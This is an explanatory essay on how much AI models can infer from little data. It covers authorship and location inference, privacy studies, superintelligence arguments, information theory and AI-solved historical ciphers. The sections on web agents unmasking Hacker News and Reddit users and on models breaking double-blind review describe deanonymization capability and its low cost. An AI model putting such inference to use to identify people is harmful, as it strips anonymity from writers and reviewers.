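Fable 5.2 named an author of 46% of recent papers on language technology, well above the reviewers' 10% to 26% in the table. But the reviewers worked in other fields, and because the question was optional, they had no reason to try hard on every paper. The gap therefore reflects effort as well as ability. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites an older survey in which 62% of reviewers could not identify the authors when names were hidden.

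*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* compares people and models more directly, but its human score of 11%, against 42% for a model, is suspiciously low. Twenty graduate researchers judged five papers each, choosing from five candidates, so random guessing would average about 20%. Guessing would score 11% or lower in only about one of every 80 such tests.

The participants also ranked the true author last 39% of the time, almost twice the 20% expected from guessing. They may have favoured better-known names, or the scoring may have handled ties badly when they had no idea who the author was. It is safer to compare the model's 42% with the 20% expected from guessing, which puts the model at about twice the baseline rather than four times. The researchers accept that senior scholars might do better than their participants.

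### What people expect a model to infer

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 American adults to read four invented online comments each and rate how likely a language model was to infer each of eight facts about the writer, including age, occupation and income. Only one of the eight facts could be inferred from each comment, but the participants did not know this. More than three-quarters of them used language models at least a few times a week.

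Participants rated the right fact as likely 48% of the time. Two of the five ratings counted as "likely", so random answers would have scored 40%. Participants did best on where the writer lived (67%) and worst on the writer's occupation (21%). About 14% of them missed the right fact in all four comments, which is about what random answers would produce. Frequent users of language models did no better than others, and age, gender and education made no measurable difference.

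People knew somewhat more than the 48% suggests. A second score gave equal weight to spotting the fact that could be inferred and dismissing the seven that could not. Its average of 0.58 implies that participants correctly dismissed about 68% of the others, so they rated a fact as likely 48% of the time when a model could infer it and at most 32% of the time when it could not. Their judgement was weak but better than chance, and they both underestimated and overestimated the models. For one kind of comment, 57% of them expected a model to infer something it could not.

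Wang and colleagues then revealed the fact and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. The rewrites worked 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. A tool that replaces personal details with placeholders succeeded in 24% of the comments where it found such details.

Paraphrasing was the most common approach, but it often left the clue in place. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, and replacing a detail with something more general worked 67%. The researchers had tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures, so the figures are useful for comparing methods but overstate how often each one works.

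The participants did not write the comments, and they knew the study was about privacy, which probably made them more alert than usual. They might judge their own posts better, because they know the facts about themselves, or worse, because familiar details seem unremarkable.

There is less evidence on expectation for photos. In *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs*, Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues (2025) gave 19 people an iPhone app that used GPT-4 to look for signs of where their photos were taken. After two weeks, 14 said they were surprised by what it could detect. One had thought that "all mountains should look the same" until the app named the place.

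The app flagged 55% of the 682 photos. Nearly four-fifths of those contained readable text, such as a street sign, so an attentive person could have noticed many of the same clues. Ma and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the results beforehand, so the study shows that participants were surprised but not how wrong their expectations were.

People using a model also do not automatically perform as well as the model itself. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 60 people tried to work out where pictures were taken. Those using an ordinary search engine did better than those using one based on a language model, and more than half of the second group had trouble deciding what to ask.

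### Why people misjudge

People often don't know which details are rare. A participant in the photo study was shocked that the app had recognised her university from a tiny emblem in the corner of a picture. Another learned that the phone company's name at the top of a screenshot can reveal which country someone is in. Both details are familiar to the person who posts them, so they seem to reveal nothing.

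People may also judge clues one at a time and overlook how much they reveal together. One comment in *Beyond PII* described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the other details, and a model could still infer that the writer lived in Munich. A participant hid the city by also removing the monarch and the ornate halls.

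An inference looks easy once someone has explained it. A reader who learns that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne may feel that anyone could have placed the writer there, although few people outside Australia know the term. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. It can make a model's achievement look trivial and make people overconfident about spotting the next clue. Asking for predictions before revealing the answer, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

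Expectations based on older models also go out of date. In May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a prizewinning story, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. By November, Desai and colleagues had found that the best models could detect AI writing as well as specialised detectors. They asked models whether a person or an AI had written each text, and which had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time, while the best current models did so about 91% of the time.

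### Successes that people share

The cases that spread online also make models look better than they are. After Scott Alexander's photo test, one reader of Astral Codex Ten tried o3 on ten pictures and posted every result. The model correctly named a resort in Costa Rica and a state park in Maryland, and after a follow-up question it came within a kilometre in Jerusalem. A fourth guess was about 3 km off. It also placed central Illinois in Japan, Buffalo in Wales and a New Jersey theme park in southern California. The median error was about 255 km.

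Suppose 1,000 people each give the model one photo, and it has a 30% chance of placing each photo within a kilometre. If only the people whose photos it places that closely post about it, readers will see about 300 successes and no failures. They cannot tell from those posts whether the model succeeds 30% of the time or 95%.

The examples in research papers can leave a similar impression. All the explanations in Desai and colleagues' main table accompany correct answers, although Fable 5.2 named the right author for only 27% of the recent public texts. However, the paper also reports the failures.

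People's achievements are also shared selectively. One commenter argued that ordinary people don't appreciate how good the best GeoGuessr players are, and pointed to clips of Trevor Rainbolt. In some, he locates pictures that show little more than blue sky. Alexander could not tell how selective the clips were, and in one of them Rainbolt says his answer was mostly luck. Still, someone who has never watched an expert may think a model's ability is superhuman when a few people already have it.

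Another commenter, Daniel Kang, thought o3's results should not have surprised anyone. He argued that specialised systems with enough training data had been beating people since at least 2016, and that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr. Alexander found this plausible, but noted that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably had less of that training, did almost as well on one test.

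### What a few dollars changes

Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile their web agent investigated. The agent identified two-thirds of the Hacker News users and a quarter of the Reddit users seeking career advice, so each correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6 for the first group and $4 to $16 for the second. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 was about 100 times cheaper than people at inferring personal facts from Reddit posts.

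Suppose an investigator needs three hours per account and charges $50 an hour. Investigating 10,000 accounts would cost $1.5 million and take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. The agent would cost $10,000 to $40,000. Hiring the investigator means choosing a few accounts, usually because someone already suspects something. The agent is cheap enough that a company or government can investigate everyone first and then decide who is interesting.

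The agent also named the wrong person for 25 of the 338 Hacker News users. At that rate, 10,000 searches would produce about 740 false identifications. Checking every result by hand would cancel much of the agent's savings, which gives a careless user a reason not to check.

Identifying who wrote a single text is cheaper still. Desai and colleagues estimate that their author-naming experiments cost about $2,700, excluding some runs. With five models and 18,677 texts, that is about three cents per answer, or 15 cents if the estimate omits the ICML reviews. At those prices, many researchers who would not hire an investigator might still pay to find out who rejected their paper.

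## Can better inference stand in for more data?

Better inference can replace some data, but not all of it. Breaking a simple cipher takes about 63 letters of ciphertext using only rough statistics about English, but about 25 using a thorough knowledge of the language. With far fewer letters and no other clues, several messages fit equally well, so no solver can tell which one the sender wrote.

Outside cryptography, nobody knows how close people or models are to the limits of what can be inferred from a given amount of data. Some writers take the photo and authorship cases as a warning that a more capable system could learn a lot from very little observation. Others think these cases are hardly relevant to how much such a system could learn.

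### The argument from surprise

Scott Alexander tested o3 on his photos because of an old dispute about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In Astral Codex Ten, he illustrates one side with a chimp that feels safe from humans in a tree because it can't imagine arrows, ladders or helicopters. Sceptics reply that people can imagine starships they can't build, so a superintelligence might do nothing wholly unforeseeable. Alexander first felt like the chimp looking at the helicopter when he watched o3 work out where photos were taken.

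The argument has five steps:

1. A photo, a paragraph or a scan often contains more information about its source than people notice.
2. Current models can use some of that information.
3. People, including experts, did not expect this.
4. People therefore tend to underestimate how much a small observation can reveal.
5. A more capable system will therefore probably learn things from little observation that people think would require much more.

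Medical scans are good evidence for the first three steps, since radiologists assumed that a chest X-ray did not reveal a patient's race. The general claim that people underestimate models is weaker, because people in *Beyond PII* both overestimated and underestimated language models, and the surprises that spread online are mostly successes. The final step is an extrapolation. Although a beach photo revealed more than people expected, a close-up of a lawn may contain no further information.

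Alexander noticed that o3 relied on clues people can understand, such as vegetation and rock type, and that it failed on the truly impossible pictures. This calmed him slightly, but he wondered whether he was just getting used to o3's ability and would soon dismiss anything as "simple pattern-matching".

When readers pointed out that Trevor Rainbolt can do similar things, Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that anyone who didn't expect a human to locate a picture of blue sky should expect even bigger surprises from a superintelligence. This is a fair warning against trusting intuition about what is possible. But much of Rainbolt's skill comes from knowing road markings, bollards and which Google car covered which region, so he too combines a sparse cue with a large store of knowledge.

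### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made a far bolder claim about inference in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a code, one bit per second. The first 4.2 million or so bits turn out to be one frame of a picture from another universe. A new frame arrives every ten years, and within a few frames people have worked out much of that universe's physics. The alien senders have no idea that anyone could learn so much.

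Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and it provides no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But he objects when people hear "limited" and assume the limit must be low. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

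The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the apple frames lack the necessary information. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

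General relativity is even harder to detect. The evidence for it included a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers found over many years of precise observation, and the bending of starlight during a solar eclipse. The apple might also be falling because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything equally. titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

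titotal was attacking a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, that the system would consider these theories likely. The weaker claim may be true, since a powerful enough mind could list general relativity among countless other possibilities. But then most of the work would come from mathematics rather than the apple, and the system would have little reason to act on that theory instead of another.

The story also shows the limits of thinking without new data. After the first frame, the best minds on Earth work for years and still have two rival theories. The second frame counts strongly against one of them, and the third forces a major revision of the other.

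### The data behind the cue

Opponents of the argument from surprise reply that although the cue was sparse, Fable 5.2 had already learned from a vast amount of text before it saw any peer review. It did not name any of the ICML reviewers it had no information about.

Photos show a similar pattern. One reader of Astral Codex Ten gave o3 a clear picture of mountains in Kyrgyzstan that showed plenty of rock and vegetation. It first guessed Colorado, then on a second try suggested Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, but nowhere in Central Asia. Another reader found that its guesses for streets in Siberia were often thousands of kilometres off. These were only a few trials of a 2025 model, but they fit the view that detail in a picture does little to help a model that has seen few pictures of the region.

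One extra fact can also help more than further reasoning. o3 ranked the Mekong fourth for Alexander's close-up of brown water, partly because dams had recently made the river clearer. When he told it the photo was from 2008, it moved the Mekong to first, although its exact guess was still about 1,100 km off.

In each of these tests, there was also a record of the answer. The phone or photographer had recorded where the picture was taken, and the conference had a record of who wrote each review. Researchers need such a record to score a model, so the tests provide little evidence of whether a model could discover something nobody knows. The opponents say that this usually requires someone to take new measurements.

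In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan, who helped re-identify the Netflix subscribers, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it. They also argue that many limits on its power are, and should be, external to the systems. On this view, people with a smarter model would still need to test a product, get permission to use it and wait for results.

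Others think they overestimate these limits. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from a group whose blog Alexander also writes for, disputes that there are strict "speed limits" on AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction would hold if most of the uncertainty were in the events themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts it among those already proved wrong or about to be. If the prediction is wrong, the public record contained more information about the future than human forecasters were using, which supports the argument from surprise.

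### What processing cannot add

Information theory has an exact rule about what a system can extract from a cue. Let X be the unknown fact, such as where someone took a photo, and let Y be the photo. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. If Z is anything calculated from Y alone, such as a sharpened image or a list of clues, then:

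I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing a cue can't add information about its source, a result called the *data processing inequality*. If two beaches would produce exactly the same photo, no calculation on that photo can tell them apart. A program can sharpen a blurred number plate, but if the blur has erased a digit, whatever the program fills in is a guess based on other plates.

A model also uses what it learned in training. Calling that W, the limit on its answer becomes:

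I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;W) + I(X;Y|W)

I(X;W) is how much the training W reveals about X without the cue Y. I(X;Y|W) is how much the cue adds for someone who already has that training. It can be much larger than I(X;Y), as when the cue is the words "hook turn" and the reader knows the term. Knowledge can therefore raise the limit on what can be inferred about X, but longer reasoning from the same cue and knowledge can't.

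The inequality does not measure how much of the available information people already use. A better reader can infer far more without violating it, as long as the cue contains information that earlier readers missed, as the chest X-rays did.

File size doesn't determine how much can be inferred either. An uncompressed 12-megapixel photo takes 288 million bits, and identifying one square kilometre of land takes 27 bits. But titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on captures no more useful information than a Game Boy camera. Yudkowsky and titotal can both accept the inequality. They disagree about how much three frames of an apple reveal about gravity.

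### How many letters fix a message

For a simple cipher, we can calculate how much data any solver needs. In a *simple substitution cipher*, the sender always replaces a given letter with the same other letter. People used these ciphers on private postcards, and *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* used such postcards to test how well GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 can transcribe and decipher old messages.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, worked out in the 1940s how long a coded message must be before only one solution is likely. He called this length the *unicity distance*. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, derives it roughly as follows:

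1. The key is a scrambled alphabet. There are 26! of these (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), or about 4 × 10²⁶, so finding the right one takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits.
2. A random letter takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. English letters are so predictable from their neighbours that they contain only about 1.5 bits each. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the *redundancy* of English.
3. Only about one in 2^(3.2n) strings of n letters is therefore sensible English. Trying every key on a message of n letters should produce about 2^(88.4 − 3.2n) sensible results by accident.
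4. That number falls to one when 3.2n = 88.4:

unicity distance = 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

A short message such as "QXXM" could stand for "book", "feel", "good" or any other four-letter word with the same pattern, and no amount of reasoning can show which is right. The 28-letter figure is an average, and the calculation is rough for very short texts, but the figure agrees with experience. Shannon found that messages of 30 letters nearly always had one solution, while with 20 letters it was usually easy to find several.

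Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, uses a redundancy of 3.53 bits per letter, which lowers the unicity distance to 25 letters. He cites an older formula by which about 31 letters make an accidental solution very unlikely, but suggests that a safer standard might be 50% above the unicity distance. He also calculates that a solver who knows only how often each three-letter sequence occurs in English can use just 1.41 bits of redundancy per letter, and so needs about 63 letters. Full knowledge of English therefore reduces the data needed by 38 letters, but not below 25.

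Knowing something about the particular message can lower the limit further. Shapiro's example is an eight-letter note, "YB: YRFGRE", which a reader wrote in the margin of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, probably in 1597. Shifting every letter 12 places in the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives "LO: LESTER", meaning Lord Leicester. Only 24 shifts are possible, so the key takes under 5 bits instead of 88. Shapiro puts the chance of such a sensible reading arising by accident at about one in 458,000. With a fully scrambled alphabet, the same eight letters would have had far too many solutions.

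A sender can also make the unicity distance infinite by using a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Depending on the key, "WNAIW" decodes to "RIVER", "WATER" or any other five-letter word. A superintelligence with only the coded text could learn only the message's length.

### The ciphers solved in 2026

In 2026, people used AI models to solve dozens of old ciphers, many of which had no existing solution that the models could have memorized. According to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The decoding took six hours, and Church said he needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period. He checked the result with Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and said that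 people had used AI to crack most of it since mid-September.

Church gave the model one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists.

The scan was a small input, but the letter's two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters are probably not a short message by Shannon's standard. A cipher that uses 100 symbols for 26 letters needs about 124 characters by Shapiro's formula, and two dozen lines should contain several times that many. If so, the letter contained enough information all along, and nobody had put in the work to extract it. Church said that AI mostly brings persistence.

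The Enigma machine is a similar case. Sciortino (2026) reports in *Un dispaccio nazista rimasto segreto per 85 anni decifrato in 10 ore* that a Bloomberg employee with no experience used GPT-6 Astra to break a German message from 1941 in ten hours. By the usual count, the army's three-rotor Enigma had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, or 67 bits. About 21 letters are therefore enough in principle to determine the setting, if the solver knows the machine's wiring. Finding the setting takes a large search but no further facts about the world.

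The security expert Bruce Schneier drew a similar lesson from an earlier solution. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, Schneier (2026) wrote that AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing, and compared this with its work in mathematics.

That cipher is a couplet by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart, printed as two lines of 32 numbers. In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) describes how the model solved it in 44 minutes. The model connected the numbers to the 32 numbered petitions they follow in Urquhart's book. The first number in each line points to a word in the first petition, the second to a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer that begins "O God uphold King Charls the Second".

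Nobody could realistically have recovered this message from the numbers alone, because each position uses a different passage of the book as its key. Without the book, almost any 64-letter text would fit, much as with a one-time pad. Earlier solvers who counted how often each number occurred were therefore unlikely to succeed. The model's achievement was to identify the book as the other data required. With the book, the answer is practically certain, because 64 letters of sensible English provide about 205 bits of redundancy. Even if the model had tried a billion different rules, that would have used up only 30 of those bits.

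Fable 5.1 then solved all but nine letters of a longer Urquhart cipher of 285 numbers. It tried several explanations for the missing letters, including misprinted numbers, but none gave readable English. Further reasoning was no longer useful, and it concluded that checking the doubtful places would require a physical copy of the 1652 book or a modern edition from 1983.

More data can also make it possible to solve a cipher that analysis may never have solved. Tomokiyo's list included a coded paragraph in a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark. *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) explains that the paragraph may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher after finding a 1578 letter with the decoded text in its margin. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because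 AI has less relevant data to work with.

Jaff had asked Fable 5.1 to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers, so its success doesn't show how many of the remaining ciphers are solvable.

### Identifying and discovering

The two sides are often talking about different tasks. *Identifying* something means picking it out from possibilities somebody has already described, while *discovering* something means finding a fact or rule that nobody has recorded.

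| Case | What was already on record | What the system had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a reviewer | The person's name and other writing | Which person it was |
| Locating a photo | Maps and pictures of the region | Which place it was |
| Sex from a retinal photo | Photos of many patients whose sex was known | A link that eye specialists did not know |
| The letter of 1809 | The French language and common types of cipher | The key and the message |
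| Relativity from a falling apple | No physics at all | A law of nature |

The boldest conclusion of the argument from surprise depends on discovery, while most of the argument's evidence is about identification. The retinal photographs are an exception, but that discovery did not come from a sparse cue. Google's networks had to learn the link from a huge collection of photographs before they could infer a new patient's sex from one picture.

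Not every discovery needs a new measurement. Nobody had recorded a full reading of the 1809 letter, yet the model worked it out from a scan of a page in print since 1969. Other archives and datasets may also contain facts that nobody has had the time or skill to extract, and a better system could find them without any new data.

Ciphers are an unusually favourable case, though. The message was designed to be recovered with a key, and a long passage of sensible French is strong evidence that the solution is right. In science, two theories can fit every existing observation equally well, and then we can only choose between them by making an observation on which they disagree.

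Better inference can still reduce the number of observations needed by choosing more informative ones. Finding one possibility among a million takes 20 yes-or-no tests if each splits the remaining possibilities in half. If each test has only a 1% chance of a "yes", it provides about 0.08 bits on average instead of 1, and the search takes about 250 tests. A system that designs better experiments could learn much faster than people. But better design can't shorten a medical trial that has to follow its patients for five years to see whether a drug works.
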